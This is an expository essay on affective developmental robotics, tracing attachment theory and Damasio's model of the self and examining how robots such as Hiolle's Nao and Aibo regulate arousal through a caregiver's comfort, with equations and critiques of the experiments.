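# Affective developmental robotics and the emergence of self through attachment and interaction

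## What would it mean for a robot to build a self through care?

Developmental roboticists build machines that acquire abilities in stages, as human infants do. They do this partly to test theories of infant development. A roboticist can build a machine with the starting abilities that a theory attributes to babies and see whether imitation or turn-taking develops as the theory predicts. Affective developmental robotics applies this approach to affect, meaning states that have a good or bad value and a degree of activation. A robot's affect consists of internal variables that play the same role, such as a number that rises with stress and falls when a person comes near. Calling these variables affect does not imply that the robot feels anything.

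### The field and its method

Minoru Asada, a roboticist at Osaka University, proposed the name "affective developmental robotics." *Towards Artificial Empathy* (Asada, 2014) describes the field's aim as building an artificial version of affective development in order to understand how it happens in humans. Engineers at Waseda University had already built robots that displayed emotion, including WAMOEBA, whose expressions depended on self-preservation and simulated hormone levels, and WE-4RII, a humanoid with a wide range of facial expressions and gestures. Asada objected that their designers had specified almost everything they did, which left the robots little room to learn to share an emotional state with a person. A programmed smile reflects its programmer's beliefs about smiling, so it cannot show how anyone learns to smile at the right moment.

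The approach is an offshoot of cognitive developmental robotics, which Asada and his colleagues developed earlier for abilities such as imitation and joint attention. *Cognitive Developmental Robotics Approach*, a project page from the Japan Science and Technology Agency, argues that nobody understands the higher human abilities well enough to engineer them directly, so attempts to do so rest on a shallow understanding. It proposes starting with a body and letting these abilities develop partly through interaction with the world. A body limits what an agent can do and sense, and those limits give its experience a structure from which it can learn. Early in development, the agent interacts mostly with its physical surroundings and forms, among other things, a representation of its own body. Later it interacts with other agents, and communication, imitation and empathy emerge.

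In practice, researchers work in a loop, starting by turning findings from neuroscience and psychology into a computational model. They simulate whatever is hard to do in hardware, above all a body that grows. Asada's example is a model by Mori and Kuniyoshi in which 198 neural oscillators drive 198 muscles, either inside a simulated womb or on a flat surface under gravity, and the researchers look for ordered movement arising from the interaction. They then test the model in robots, animals or people, and revise it. A second line of work informs psychology through brain imaging, experiments on human or animal subjects, and the use of robots as experimental apparatus. A robot can repeat the same gesture with the same timing for every participant, which a human actor cannot.

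A success in such a loop shows that a mechanism is enough to produce a behaviour in that machine, under those assumptions, but not that infants use the same mechanism. The successes so far are also partial. Asada wrote in 2014 that no computational model yet explained the whole course of development he described, from catching another's emotion to sympathy and envy.

Two groups have done much of this research. One, led by Lola Cañamero at the University of Hertfordshire, took its principles from the psychology of attachment. *Arousal regulation and affective adaptation to human responsiveness by a robot* (Hiolle, Lewis and Cañamero, 2014) describes a "baby" robot that explores an unfamiliar environment, asks a person for help when novelty drives its arousal too high, and goes back to exploring once the person has calmed it. The group wanted to know how the person's responsiveness changes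 what the robot explores and learns.

Asada's group at Osaka asked how a robot that at first only matches another's emotional state could come to treat that state as someone else's. Asada proposed that the sense of self and the capacity for empathy develop together. Most of the robot experiments in this literature date from 2005 to 2015.

### Attachment: a regulator with another person in it

The psychology that Cañamero's group borrowed began with the British psychiatrist John Bowlby. *An Ethological Approach to Personality Development* (Ainsworth and Bowlby, 1991), a retrospect he wrote with his long-time collaborator, the psychologist Mary Ainsworth, traces his interest to volunteer work in a residential school for maladjusted children. Two children there, one of them an affectionless adolescent who had never had a stable mother figure, were largely why he chose child psychiatry. His first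 systematic research, begun later at the London Child Guidance Clinic, compared 44 juvenile thieves with a control group and showed that prolonged separation from the mother, or deprivation of her care, was much more common among the thieves. Bowlby found nothing in the psychoanalysis of the day that explained why separation should matter so much. Konrad Lorenz's studies of imprinting in birds gave him a lead by showing that a strong social bond could form without food as a reward. In 1958 he proposed that human babies come equipped with a handful of behaviours (crying, sucking, smiling, clinging and following) that mature at different times and gradually converge on one principal caregiver. He argued that the biological function of these behaviours is protection.

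Bowlby also drew on systems theory, which is what makes his attachment theory attractive to engineers. Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, summarise his attachment system as a homeostatic controller, which keeps internal variables within the range a system needs to go on working, as a body does with its temperature. The infant tracks how accessible the protective figure is. When a threat or separation pushes that estimate below a set-point, the infant cries, reaches or follows. Alarm, fatigue, illness, pain, hunger and even unfamiliarity can trigger the process.

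Bowlby first took the set-point to be physical proximity and later the attachment figure's availability as the infant judges it. It is now usually understood as felt security. A camera can estimate distance, but a roboticist has to replace felt security with something a program can compute, and that choice implies a theory of what security consists of. Cañamero's group chose two variables, arousal and comfort. Arousal rises with novelty or stress. Comfort rises when the robot sees a person or registers a touch, and it lowers arousal.

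A caregiver is a safe haven the infant can retreat to under threat and a secure base to explore from when nothing threatens. Ainsworth brought the idea of the secure base from Toronto, where her teacher William Blatz had argued that children's appetite for change drives them to explore. Exploring is itself unsettling, he argued, but children can bear it if they are confident of finding comfort when they retreat to a parent. So attachment and exploration support each other, and a child who is sure of the caregiver explores further afield. Attachment in this strict sense is narrower than affection. By Ainsworth's criteria, as Khan and Blagrove set them out, a bond may be lasting, specific to one figure and painful to break without being an attachment. The individual must also turn to the partner for security and use the partner as a base for exploring.

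Ainsworth devised a laboratory test of these ideas, the Strange Situation. According to Simply Psychology's *Mary Ainsworth*, it has eight episodes of about three minutes each, in which a mother, her infant and a stranger come together, part and reunite. *Attachment, Exploration, and Separation* (Ainsworth and Bell, 1970), an early report, covered 56 white, middle-class American infants about one year old. When the mother left, the infants explored less and cried and searched more.

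The reunions turned out to be the most informative part. Ainsworth (1979), in *Infant—Mother Attachment*, sorted the infants into three main groups:

- Secure infants explored freely while the mother was there, were often upset when she went, and sought contact or interaction with her when she came back.
- Ambivalent infants tended to be anxious even before the separation, took it very hard, and at the reunion both sought close contact and resisted it.
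- Avoidant infants rarely cried when the mother left, and on her return they ignored her or mixed approach with avoidance.

The avoidant babies were less sturdy than they looked. At home they were angrier than either of the other groups, and their mothers, alone in the sample, all had a deep aversion to close bodily contact. Ainsworth read the avoidance as a defence that lets the baby stay within tolerable range of a mother likely to rebuff it. Bowlby had likewise warned that observers can mistake a defensive child for a healthily independent one.

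Mothers of secure infants had responded more sensitively to their babies' signals throughout the first year, during feeding, holding and face-to-face play. Ainsworth proposed that these babies form crude expectations at first, and eventually an inner "working model" of the mother as accessible and responsive. A baby whose mother responds late, inappropriately or not at all has no basis for such a model and does not know what to expect.

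That leaves the direction of cause uncertain. Ainsworth thought maternal behaviour explained the differences in her own sample, but she acknowledged two studies suggesting that ambivalent infants may be difficult from birth, and a difficult baby is harder to respond to well. With a robot, unlike a family, an experimenter can run the identical "infant" with an attentive caregiver and then with a neglectful one, and any difference must come from the care. The drawback is that the infant is now a short program. It is also unclear which caregiver should count as the good one, since Hiolle and colleagues, drawing on the attachment literature, note that no single style of care is best for every infant or every culture.

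### Damasio's three layers

A working model of the mother is a model of someone else, so it leaves open what a self might consist of. The obvious candidate for an answer is the work of the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who ties the self to the regulation of the body. Damasio specifies what has to represent what, which is the kind of detail a roboticist can use. *Probing for consciousness in machines*, a 2025 paper, goes too far in presenting his theory of consciousness as the only one with a detailed mechanistic explanation, since rival theories propose mechanisms as well.

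One of his own examples will carry through all the layers. A pedestrian is crossing a street and a car comes at her fast.

The lowest layer, the protoself, is active before the car appears. In *The Feeling of What Happens*, Damasio (1999) defines it as a coherent collection of neural patterns that map the organism's physical state from moment to moment, including its blood chemistry, viscera, sense of balance, muscles and joints. Much of this is interoception, the sensing of one's own body from within. As the car approaches, the pedestrian's eye and neck muscles adjust to keep it in focus, and her heart, gut and skin react, all of which changes the body maps. In the 1999 book, she is not conscious of the protoself. It does not perceive or know anything, and Damasio distinguishes it from the little observer in the head proposed in older neurology.

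In a later talk, *The Quest to Understand Consciousness*, Damasio (2011) argued that a self needs a reference point that hardly changes from one day to the next. The body's interior provides this stability, unlike the outside world, because an organism falls ill or dies if its internal chemistry strays far from its normal range.

The pedestrian's brain now holds a map of the car and a changing map of her body, but Damasio insists that these changes are not yet enough for consciousness. The core self also requires a second-order map, which registers her body as it was, the car's arrival, and her body as the car has changed it. He guesses that this map arises from several brain regions working together, chiefly the thalamus and the cingulate cortex. It produces a wordless account of an organism changed by an object, which the pedestrian experiences as a feeling that this is happening to her.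 It also sharpens her attention to the car. If she thinks "I see a car coming", she is putting that wordless account into words. Someone watching from a third-floor window undergoes the same kind of process from another perspective. The core self comes in pulses, one for each object that engages the organism, and any object can trigger a pulse.

That evening she tells a friend about it. Damasio holds that memory stores the body's reaction to an object along with the object's appearance, so recalling the car partly revives the fright. The recalled car then acts as a new object and sets off its own pulse of core self. She also remembers that she was late for work, that she has always been careless at crossings, and that she means to take the quieter street tomorrow. When such memories and plans become active, they make up the autobiographical self, which grows and changes throughout life. The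 autobiographical self depends on the core self. During certain epileptic seizures, a patient still has her memories but cannot retrieve them without the core self.

Damasio revised this scheme in *Self Comes to Mind* (2010), and Tougaw's course notes, *Antonio Damasio, The Feeling of What Happens & Self Comes to Mind* (2013), reproduce the main passages. The three layers remain, but the protoself now generates "primordial feelings", spontaneous, wordless feelings of the living body that range from pleasure to pain and arise in the brain stem whenever a person is awake. This is a large change for robotics. Under the 1999 definition, a builder might plausibly claim a rudimentary protoself for any machine that keeps an up-to-date map of its own internal condition, since nobody is conscious of the protoself. Such a map would not meet the 2010 definition because it would lack primordial feelings.

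When Damasio wrote in 2010 that the self "is built in stages", he chiefly meant levels of construction that are all active at once in a waking adult, in separate but coordinated parts of the brain. He made a more modest claim about development in 1999, when he expected early life to consist of little more than the core self repeated, with the autobiographical self growing as memories accumulate. A robot therefore does not pass through Damasio's stages merely by acquiring one skill after another.

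His definitions give the caregiver no special place either. For the core self, a mother's face is an object like the car. The idea of a self built through care comes from combining his theory with Bowlby's. When an infant is in distress, its body is far from its comfortable range. A particular person appears, and the distress subsides. If the infant's brain represents that this person changed its state, then by Damasio's criterion the infant has a pulse of core self. Few objects in a baby's life change its state as often or as strongly as this person does. Over months, memories of such episodes could begin to form an autobiography. This is a reasonable conjecture, and it is concrete enough for someone to try building it.

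### Behaviour, representation and feeling

Suppose someone builds such a robot, and it turns to its caregiver when stressed and settles when touched. Asking whether it has a self raises at least three separate questions, and evidence that answers one can leave the others unanswered.

One question is whether the robot behaves as if it had a self. Observers can answer this by watching, much as Ainsworth's did, but the avoidant infants showed that behaviour is a poor guide to what lies behind it. Damasio describes a starker case, a patient who stopped mid-sentence during an absence seizure. The man drank from a cup, touched a vase, stood and walked to the door, all without answering to his name. He was awake and could find his way around the room, but in Damasio's interpretation his sense of self had been suspended.

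Whether a robot represents itself depends on what its program contains, which researchers can examine far more directly than they can an infant's mind. They can read the code, follow a variable as it changes, or delete a component and see what the robot can no longer do. It is harder to decide how much the program must represent before the robot has a self. A single number for arousal registers something about the robot's own condition, but a thermostat registers a temperature and nobody credits it with a self. A map of its own body that the robot uses to tell its movements from other people's would represent much more. Damasio's core self requires, more specifically, a record that links an object to the change it has caused in the system's own state. A robot whose arousal only falls when a face comes into view has undergone such a change without representing it.

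Neither the video nor the code can settle whether these robots feel anything. Damasio describes patients who have feelings but show hardly any behaviour, because damage to one part of the brain stem has left them almost completely paralysed but fully conscious. He also reports an unconscious patient in a vegetative state whose brain scan showed activity in the usual face-processing area when doctors presented familiar faces. The brain was still representing the faces, although as far as anyone could tell the patient was not aware of them. Damasio distinguishes between an emotion, the feeling of that emotion, and the knowledge that one has the feeling. The variables in these robots correspond at most to the emotion.

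A faithful copy of Damasio's scheme would not settle the matter either. *The Feeling of What Happens* divides consciousness into two problems: how neural patterns become mental images, and how a sense of self arises among those images. Damasio addresses the second and leaves the first largely open, conceding an explanatory gap. *The self and conscious experience* (2024) makes a related complaint, that most theories of the self, including his, do not adequately explain what part conscious experience plays in producing it. An engineer can build the second-order map, but whether anything in the machine would then correspond to the pedestrian's fright depends on the step from patterns to images, which Damasio left unexplained.

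## How does a robot come to seek comfort from a person?

In the fifteen years or so before Hiolle and colleagues described their "baby" robot in 2014, other roboticists had tried most of its features separately. Looking at those earlier robots first makes it easier to see what the 2014 robot does and what it leaves out.

### Earlier robots

Cynthia Breazeal's Kismet, a social robot of the late 1990s, relied on people to keep its internal state within range by changing how much they stimulated it. According to Hiolle's doctoral thesis, *A Developmental Approach to the Study of Affective Bonds for Human-Robot Interaction* (2015), Kismet had drives for playing with objects, for face-to-face contact and for rest. Each drive was a number with a satisfactory middle range, and Kismet's arousal rose when a drive went above that range and fell when it went below. Arousal helped select a facial expression.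 If someone waved a toy at Kismet for too long, it made an angry face, which Breazeal intended as a cue to stop. When the person stopped, the drive came back down. Hiolle's robots have a separate variable for comfort, so a pat on the head can calm them while the toy is still there.

Likhachev and Arkin (2000), in *Robotic comfort zones*, borrowed from Bowlby directly. They gave a robot an attachment object and had it compute a pull towards that object at every moment:

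$A = N \times \alpha \times \varphi(C) \times D$

$N$ is a fixed maximum. The user sets the bond quality $\alpha$, where 1 represents a "normal mother", higher values an over-caring one, and 0 a mother who gives no care, in which case the pull vanishes. $\varphi(C)$ increases as the robot's comfort $C$ drops from 1 (full comfort) towards −1. $D$ is zero inside a "safe zone" around the object, rises steadily with distance across a surrounding "comfort zone", and stays at 1 beyond that.

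Likhachev and Arkin's Nomad robot explored a room full of chairs for five minutes at a time, with a potted tree as its attachment object and a comfort zone three metres wide. It got as far as some tables on the far side when its comfort was set to 1, but never reached the chairs when it was set to −1. They fixed the comfort level before each run and left for later how a robot should work out its own comfort, so staying close to the tree did not make an uncomfortable robot more comfortable. At any given comfort level, their formula makes a more caring "mother" hold the robot closer, whereas Ainsworth's babies with sensitive mothers explored freely. To reproduce her finding, the model would also need good care to raise comfort.

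*From Imprinting to Adaptation* describes a robot that Blanchard and Cañamero built in 2005, which learned for itself what to stay near. They modelled it on the imprinting that Lorenz made famous in geese. The robot, a wheeled Koala, used infrared sensors to detect how close an object was and could roll forwards or backwards. When switched on, it stored its first distance reading as a "goal perception". If the box or person in front of it then moved, the robot moved until its reading matched the goal again, going faster the bigger the mismatch, so it appeared to follow them. The goal also shifted towards each new reading, by less and less over time, so that it amounted to the average of everything the robot had sensed since it was switched on. Blanchard and Cañamero ran ten tests with the box nearby at the start and ten with it further away. In the runs they show, the goal fluctuated at first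 and then settled.

Blanchard and Cañamero then let comfort control the learning. Touch made the robot comfortable, and they weighted each reading in the average by the robot's comfort at that moment. Readings taken while somebody was stroking the robot therefore counted far more than readings of a bare wall, and the robot would come to seek the distance at which people had treated it well. They also gave the robot several goals, some of which changed slowly and others quickly. They were thinking of an infant whose devoted caregiver is replaced by a more distant one. An infant that could not relearn would keep misjudging the new caregiver and stay miserable.

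Left alone, though, this robot did not move, because the only perception it had ever had was also the best it knew. Blanchard and Cañamero, in *Modulation of exploratory behavior for adaptation to the context*, fixed this by adding a need for novelty. When nothing unexpected had happened for a while, the robot rolled towards a box about 80 centimetres away, pausing once its motion changed what it sensed. Its response to the change depended on a number representing affect. It carried on smoothly towards the box if affect was positive, but backed away and then crept forward again if affect was negative. The experimenters set this number by hand, but they suggested that it could depend on how close the robot was to an object of attachment. A robot built that way would explore more boldly near the object. Hiolle describes a further version, already quite close to Ainsworth's secure base, in which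 the robot explored when it had recently received plenty of comfort and otherwise retreated to the nearest perception it associated with comfort.

The Hertfordshire group was by then arguing more broadly for attachment in robots, including humanoid ones. Hiolle and colleagues cite *Attachment bonds for Human-like Robots* (Cañamero, Blanchard and Nadel, 2006) for the argument that a robot can be too autonomous. On this view, a robot that manages everything alone may adapt badly to the people around it and behave selfishly towards them, so sometimes having to ask for help is an advantage.

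### From a camera image to a measure of novelty

The 2014 robot is a Nao, a small humanoid. It stands at a table where the experimenters have placed coloured rubber cubes and balls on a black cloth. It explores by stepping sideways along the table, at most six steps in one direction before it turns back, which gives it seven views of the scene. About every 300 milliseconds, it takes an image, learns from it, updates its arousal and comfort, and selects a behaviour.

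A standard edge-detection program finds outlines in the image and keeps the three largest closed ones. For an outline, it computes seven numbers: the area, the perimeter, the horizontal and vertical position of the centre, and the average red, green and blue values inside. It sorts each number into one of 50 bins, which gives a string of 350 ones and zeros. The robot has only this string to learn from, and no notion of a cube or a ball. Because the string encodes size and position, the same ball produces a different string when the robot sees it from one step further along.

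Two neural networks learn the pattern at every step. One is a Hopfield network, which stores whole patterns. Given an input, its units switch on and off until they settle into the stored pattern most like it. The network reproduces an input almost exactly if the robot has encountered it often, but settles on a different pattern if the input is new, leaving many units mismatched. Hiolle and colleagues call the total mismatch the recall error.

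The other network is a self-organising map, which sorts inputs into categories. Each unit of the map holds a set of weights that works as a template. The map finds the template that best matches the input and shifts it, along with some of its neighbours, towards the input. An unfamiliar pattern lies far from every template, so it causes a larger shift than a familiar one. The robot adds up all the changes in weights during the step.

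Stimulation is half the sum of the two results:

$Stim(t) = \dfrac{\text{recall error} + \text{weight change}}{2}$

Hiolle and colleagues chose these two networks because researchers understand their dynamics well and because one network recalls while the other classifies. The formula measures how much trouble the robot has learning, so the same table can be highly stimulating in the first minute and dull in the third.

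In an earlier version, this measure of novelty also depended on how long the robot had been running. *Eliciting caregiving behaviour in dyadic human-robot attachment-like interactions* (Hiolle, Cañamero and colleagues, 2012) used much the same design on Sony's robot dog, the Aibo. The map's learning rate halved over the first 500 steps, so an equally strange pattern changed the weights half as much at step 500 as at the start. Some of the Aibo's growing calm must therefore have come from the falling learning rate.

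### Arousal, comfort and the choice of what to do

The idea that novelty drives arousal comes from the mid-twentieth-century psychologists Donald Hebb and Daniel Berlyne. Berlyne held that animals explore when their arousal is low, and that novel, complex or incongruous things create internal conflict and raise arousal. On this view, animals do best at a moderate level of arousal. Hiolle added the attachment figure as an outside regulator of arousal.

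When the robot has little or no comfort (0.1 or less), its arousal is a running average of stimulation:

$Ar(t) = \dfrac{5 \times Ar(t-1) + Stim(t)}{6}$

The 5 is a time window that sets how much the past counts. Suppose arousal is 0.3 when the robot steps in front of unfamiliar toys, and stimulation jumps to 0.9 and stays there. Over the next four cycles, arousal climbs to 0.40, 0.48, 0.55 and 0.61. If the jump had lasted only one cycle, arousal would have reached 0.40 and then fallen back. Without this smoothing, the robot might switch behaviour at every flicker in the camera image.

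Two thresholds turn the number into action:

- Below 0.4, the robot steps sideways to find something new.
- Between 0.4 and 0.6, it stays where it is and goes on learning the scene in front of it.
- At 0.6 or above, it stops exploring and moves its head in search of a human face. If it finds one, it follows the face with its gaze.

In the example, the robot starts looking for a person 1.2 seconds after the toys come into view. This visible searching is the Nao's call for help. The Aibo had two arousal values, one that changed quickly and one that changed slowly. It barked when the quick one rose sharply, but it looked around for a face only if the slow one stayed high.

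Suppose that somebody responds. The robot detects a face with its camera or a touch with the sensors on its head, and comfort builds up as another running average:

$Comf(t) = \dfrac{\tau \times Comf(t-1) + \text{touch} + \text{face}}{\tau + 1}$

Here $\tau$ is the time window for comfort. Once the robot no longer senses the person, comfort decays by a fixed proportion at each step, which Hiolle and colleagues call the trace rate, $\beta$:

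$Comf(t) = \beta \times Comf(t-1)$

Whenever comfort is above 0.1, the robot stops averaging stimulation into its arousal and subtracts comfort instead:

$Ar(t) = Ar(t-1) - 0.6 \times Comf(t)$

With comfort at 0.5, this lowers arousal by 0.3 in a single step, enough to bring it from the level at which the robot calls for help to the level at which it moves on. Less comfort can leave arousal in the middle band, where the robot stays and learns.

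The subtraction has some basis in physiology. Research on infants suggests that a caregiver's comfort releases opioids in the baby's body, which reduce its stress response, including cortisol. Stevens and Zhang simulated this process in 2009, and Hiolle rebuilt their simulation to compare it with his model. In their simulation, stimuli raise arousal while opioids lower it, and arousal simultaneously fades by itself, so a sufficiently alarming stimulus can outweigh the comfort. This cannot happen in the 2014 robot, because its calculation excludes stimulation while comfort is above 0.1. The robot therefore calms as fast in front of an unfamiliar object as in front of a familiar one. This is a crude picture of a frightened infant, but it makes the caregiver's effect very easy to trace. Htet (2024) takes the same general approach, treating the attachment bond as a dynamical system and using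 an embodied robot to explore relationships between caregivers and children.

Arousal can also fall when nobody responds. As the networks keep learning, the scene becomes familiar, stimulation decreases, and the average falls too. Hiolle and colleagues compare this to an infant slowly calming itself.

### The needy robot and the independent robot

Hiolle and colleagues created two characters from this design by changing two parameters. The "needy" robot has a comfort time window of 3 and a trace rate of 0.7, while the "independent" robot has 8 and 0.95. Everything else is identical, including the thresholds and the way novelty raises arousal, so the needy robot is not more easily upset. The two differ only in what happens to comfort after it arrives.

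The trace rate largely determines how long comfort lasts after the person leaves. For example, if comfort starts to decay from 0.5, the robot multiplies it by a trace rate of either 0.7 or 0.95 every 300 milliseconds, and the effect ends when comfort reaches the cut-off of 0.1.

| Steps | Seconds | Comfort, needy | Comfort, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
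| 4 | 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.08 (effect over) | 0.39 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| 31 | 9.3 | 0.00 | 0.10 (just above the cut-off) |
| 32 | 9.6 | 0.00 | 0.097 (effect over) |

The needy robot is exposed to novelty again after about a second and a half, and the independent one after nearly ten seconds. The second figure agrees with recordings of the independent robot, in which Hiolle and colleagues saw comfort persist for up to 10 seconds. Both times are counted from when the sensor signals reach zero, which happens slightly after the touch or face is gone because the robot keeps a fading trace of each. A trace that shrinks by a fixed proportion never actually reaches zero, so the program must treat it as zero below some threshold, which the published equations do not specify.

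Suppose the person's attention has brought arousal down to zero and the objects in view still produce a stimulation of 0.9. After the comfort wears off, arousal takes seven more steps to return to 0.6. The needy robot would start searching for a face again about 3.3 seconds after its comfort began to fade, and the independent robot after about 11.4 seconds. In practice the interval varies because a calm robot moves along the table and sees other things.

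The time window also affects how quickly the robot is comforted. If a person rests a hand on the robot's head while staying out of the camera's view, the needy robot's comfort rises from zero to above 0.5 on the third step, while the independent robot's doesn't pass 0.5 until the sixth. The needy robot is therefore easier to comfort quickly, although it also needs comfort again sooner.

Whether a given trace rate makes a robot needy or independent depends on the machine. On the Aibo, a rate of 0.95 produced the *needy* robot and 0.995 the independent one. The labels depend on the machine partly because the Aibo updated its arousal ten times a second and the Nao only about three times, so losing the same proportion per update used up comfort much faster on the Aibo.

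### What the designers supplied and what the robot learned

Very little of this comfort-seeking is learned. Hiolle and colleagues programmed the robot to search for a face when its arousal reaches a set level, and to be soothed by touch. They also chose how much a face soothes compared with a touch, and changed this between versions. On the Aibo, a stroke and a visible face each counted for 0.5. The general model in Hiolle's thesis gives touch 1.0 and a face 0.2. In the 2014 equations, each counts for 1 at full strength. The robot does not learn that touch is pleasant, or that looking for people tends to lead to it.

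The robot does learn what the objects on the table look like. The two networks change with experience, and this changes what counts as new to the robot. Its designers fixed everything else in the basic design, though an adaptive version in the same paper also tracks how often the robot's calls succeed.

The model shouldn't be faulted entirely for its built-in calls, since the infant in Bowlby's theory also starts with them. But the infant's calls come to be directed at one caregiver, and the Nao's cannot, because its face detector reports only whether a face is present and the robot responds to any face in the same way. The 2005 Koala came closer to forming a tie, although what it learned to stay near was only a reading on a distance sensor. Being comforted changed what the Koala sought, whereas it changes the Nao's arousal for a few seconds and has no lasting effect except indirectly, through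 what the robot goes on to look at.

The robot's arousal rises with recall error and weight change as it learns camera images. Battery charge, motor temperature and joint load do not affect it, even though the word "arousal" suggests a body under strain. A Nao with an almost flat battery, facing cubes it knows well, would have low arousal and would keep stepping along the table. Arousal is therefore a poor match for Damasio's protoself, which maps the state of the body.

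Earlier designers intended a robot's comfort to depend on its body. Likhachev and Arkin proposed basing comfort partly on remaining energy, internal temperature and damage, with low energy standing in for hunger and damage for pain, but their robot used a comfort level fixed in advance. Blanchard and Cañamero defined comfort by how close a robot's internal variables were to their ideal values, and then used touch as its source. Hiolle and colleagues deliberately dropped the bodily requirement for the Aibo. They reasoned that a robot starting with almost no knowledge should prioritize building up stable learning, so its central variable did not have to represent a physical need. Their robots instead regulate an internal variable that reflects the state of their learning.

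## What does a caregiver's responsiveness change in the robot?

Because these robots' arousal comes from learning, soothing one also affects what it looks at next, and therefore what it learns. Hiolle and Cañamero (2008), in *Why should you care?*, tested this with an Aibo exploring a small arena. In some runs a person comforted the robot when it called, and in others the person left it alone.

A calm Aibo turns away to look for something new, so the responsive person's interventions drew it away from the most novel and complex parts of the arena. But by the end of every run, the robot had learned everything it could see. Its arousal stayed below the lower threshold and it kept turning quickly on the spot, which Hiolle and colleagues later called a "bored state". They concluded that neither constant attention nor total neglect was ideal. In such a small arena, care seems to have affected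 how the robot learned more than what it eventually knew.

### Did the comforted robot learn better?

In a 2012 study by Hiolle and colleagues, an experimenter acted as a caring caregiver in ten ten-minute runs and as an uncaring one in ten more. The caring caregiver answered the robot's every call. The uncaring one stroked the robot a few times at the start, when everything was new to it, and then left it alone. The robot's average recall error was 0.346 with the caring caregiver and 0.646 with the uncaring one. The average weight change in its self-organising map differed much less, at 0.599 against 0.643. Hiolle and colleagues reported the results as significant at the 5% level and concluded that the robot learned the play mat better with the caring caregiver. They attributed this to the neglected robot spending its time looking for a person, so that it saw the toys less often and less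 regularly.

Both numbers are averages over the period when the robot was still learning, so they reflect both how well it had learned and what it was looking at. An Aibo searching for a face swings its head, which keeps changing the camera image and makes errors more likely. Some of the neglected robot's extra error could come from searching.

Hiolle added an intermediate style of care in his thesis, with one five-minute run for each style:

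| | High responsiveness | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time exploring | 35% | 22% | 11% |
| Time attending to one view | 39% | 58% | 45% |
| Time searching for a face | 16% | 21% | 39% |
| Distinct patterns encountered | 771 | 541 | 374 |
| Average distance from the best-matching template | 0.12 | 0.029 | 0.064 |
| Average recall error | 1.44 | 1.01 | 0.84 |

The most attentive caregiver gave the robot the most varied experience, but the robot moved on before it had learned each view thoroughly. With medium care, it stayed put longer and its templates most closely matched what it saw. Hiolle suggests that the least attended robot did worse than with medium care because its head was so often moving. The result gives caregivers a reason to hold back a little, but it rests on a single run per caregiving style.

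The recall errors also reverse the 2012 result, since here the robot with the most attentive caregiver made the largest errors. The thesis runs were half as long, and comfort wore off within a few tenths of a second. Either difference might explain the reversal. In a longer run, a robot that moves on quickly has time to come back to each toy and learn it properly, so whether responsive care improves this robot's learning seems to depend on how long the run lasts.

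### One caregiver, two robots

In the first two of their 2014 Nao experiments, Hiolle and colleagues replaced the human caregiver with a program so they could compare the needy and independent robots under identical care. One second after the robot began searching for a face, the program changed the robot's face and touch variables as if someone had come. They chose one second because a person standing nearby typically took about that long to respond. This removed the variation in human timing, but it also means that nobody comforted the robot in these experiments.

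The first experiment used a table with only a few objects, and each robot made ten runs. In the runs that Hiolle and colleagues present, both robots reached the far end after about 50 seconds and were back at the start after about 83. The needy robot asked for comfort much more often, and its arousal was more often in the middle band, where a robot stands still and learns.

Hiolle and colleagues concluded that the two robots need different styles of care to explore equally well, but they measured how much comfort each robot requested, which may be more than it needed. The program followed the same rule for both robots, answering every request, so the robots determined how often it acted. The researchers did not try giving the needy robot less comfort than it requested. Without comfort, it would still have calmed down as the objects became familiar, only more slowly, and the experiment did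 not show how much this would have reduced its exploration.

The second experiment used a table crowded with objects, and each robot again ran ten times. This time the independent robot was faster, taking 140 seconds to go through the setup twice, while the needy robot took 170. Only the needy robot asked for comfort more often than it had at the simpler table, and it also stayed longer in front of what it was looking at, because its comfort wore off before its arousal could fall far enough for it to move on.

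Hiolle and colleagues report the 30-second difference without an average, a measure of spread or a statistical test. They write that all ten runs were very similar and show a representative one. The fixed table and automated caregiver left little room for chance, so the difference may well be real, but readers cannot check how much the times varied. The two robots also differed in both the time window and the trace rate, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these parameters.

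Hiolle and colleagues concluded that the independent robot explored more and the needy robot learned more. They did not test what either robot remembered, but inferred the extra learning from how long the needy robot spent in front of new objects and from the fall in its arousal from high to medium while it was there. The time is reasonable evidence, since both networks learn at every step and repetition strengthens a pattern. The fall in arousal is much weaker evidence, because comfort also lowers arousal and the needy robot received more of it. Elsewhere in the paper, they count such a fall as a sign of learning only when comfort has not directly caused it.

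The experimenters could easily have tested recall by switching off learning after both robots had spent the same time at the table, showing each robot the same views and comparing the recall errors. The independent robot might have done better than expected, since it finished its two passes half a minute sooner and could have used that time to look again.

### A robot that estimates its caregiver's responsiveness

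In the third experiment, the robot adjusted its own neediness. It kept a running estimate, $R$, of how responsive the person was, starting at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate changed only while the robot was looking for a person. If comfort was above 0.1, the estimate rose:

$R(t) = R(t-1) + 0.03 \times (1 - R(t-1))$

If comfort was lower than that, it fell:

$R(t) = R(t-1) - 0.03 \times (1 - R(t-1))$

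The robot then used the estimate to reset the trace rate $\beta$ and the time window $\tau$, the two parameters that distinguish a needy robot from an independent one:

$\beta = 0.7 + 0.3 \times (1 - R)$

$\tau = 3 + 7 \times (1 - R)$

If the person has answered nearly every request and $R$ has reached 0.9, then $\beta$ is 0.73 and $\tau$ is 3.7, close to the needy robot's values. If the person has mostly ignored the robot and $R$ has fallen to 0.2, then $\beta$ is 0.94 and $\tau$ is 8.6, about the same as the independent robot's. At the Nao's rate of one update every 300 milliseconds, comfort that starts to fade from 0.5 would keep calming the robot for about 1.8 seconds when $R$ is 0.9 and about 8.1 seconds when $R$ is 0.2.

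The rule for lowering the estimate increases the gap between $R$ and 1 by 3% at each unanswered step, so the estimate falls slowly when it is high and faster as it gets lower. With unanswered searching, it would take about 23 seconds to reach zero from 0.9, but only about 7 from 0.5. A robot with a good history of care is therefore slower to give up on its caregiver, which is plausible even if nobody intended it. Nothing in the published equation stops the estimate at zero, where the trace rate would be 1 and comfort would never fade. Hiolle and colleagues state that $R$ stays between 0 and 1, so their program presumably includes a limit that the equation omits.

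This time the experimenter acted as the caregiver in five runs at the crowded table, alternating between periods of answering promptly and periods of hardly answering. In the run described, the estimate rose over roughly the first 140 seconds and the robot became needier. The experimenter stopped responding after 150 seconds, and the estimate fell during two unanswered searches, at about 170 and 240 seconds. When the experimenter comforted the robot again at about 320 seconds, its arousal dropped to a low level and it went off to explore. The effect of the comfort lasted visibly longer than before.

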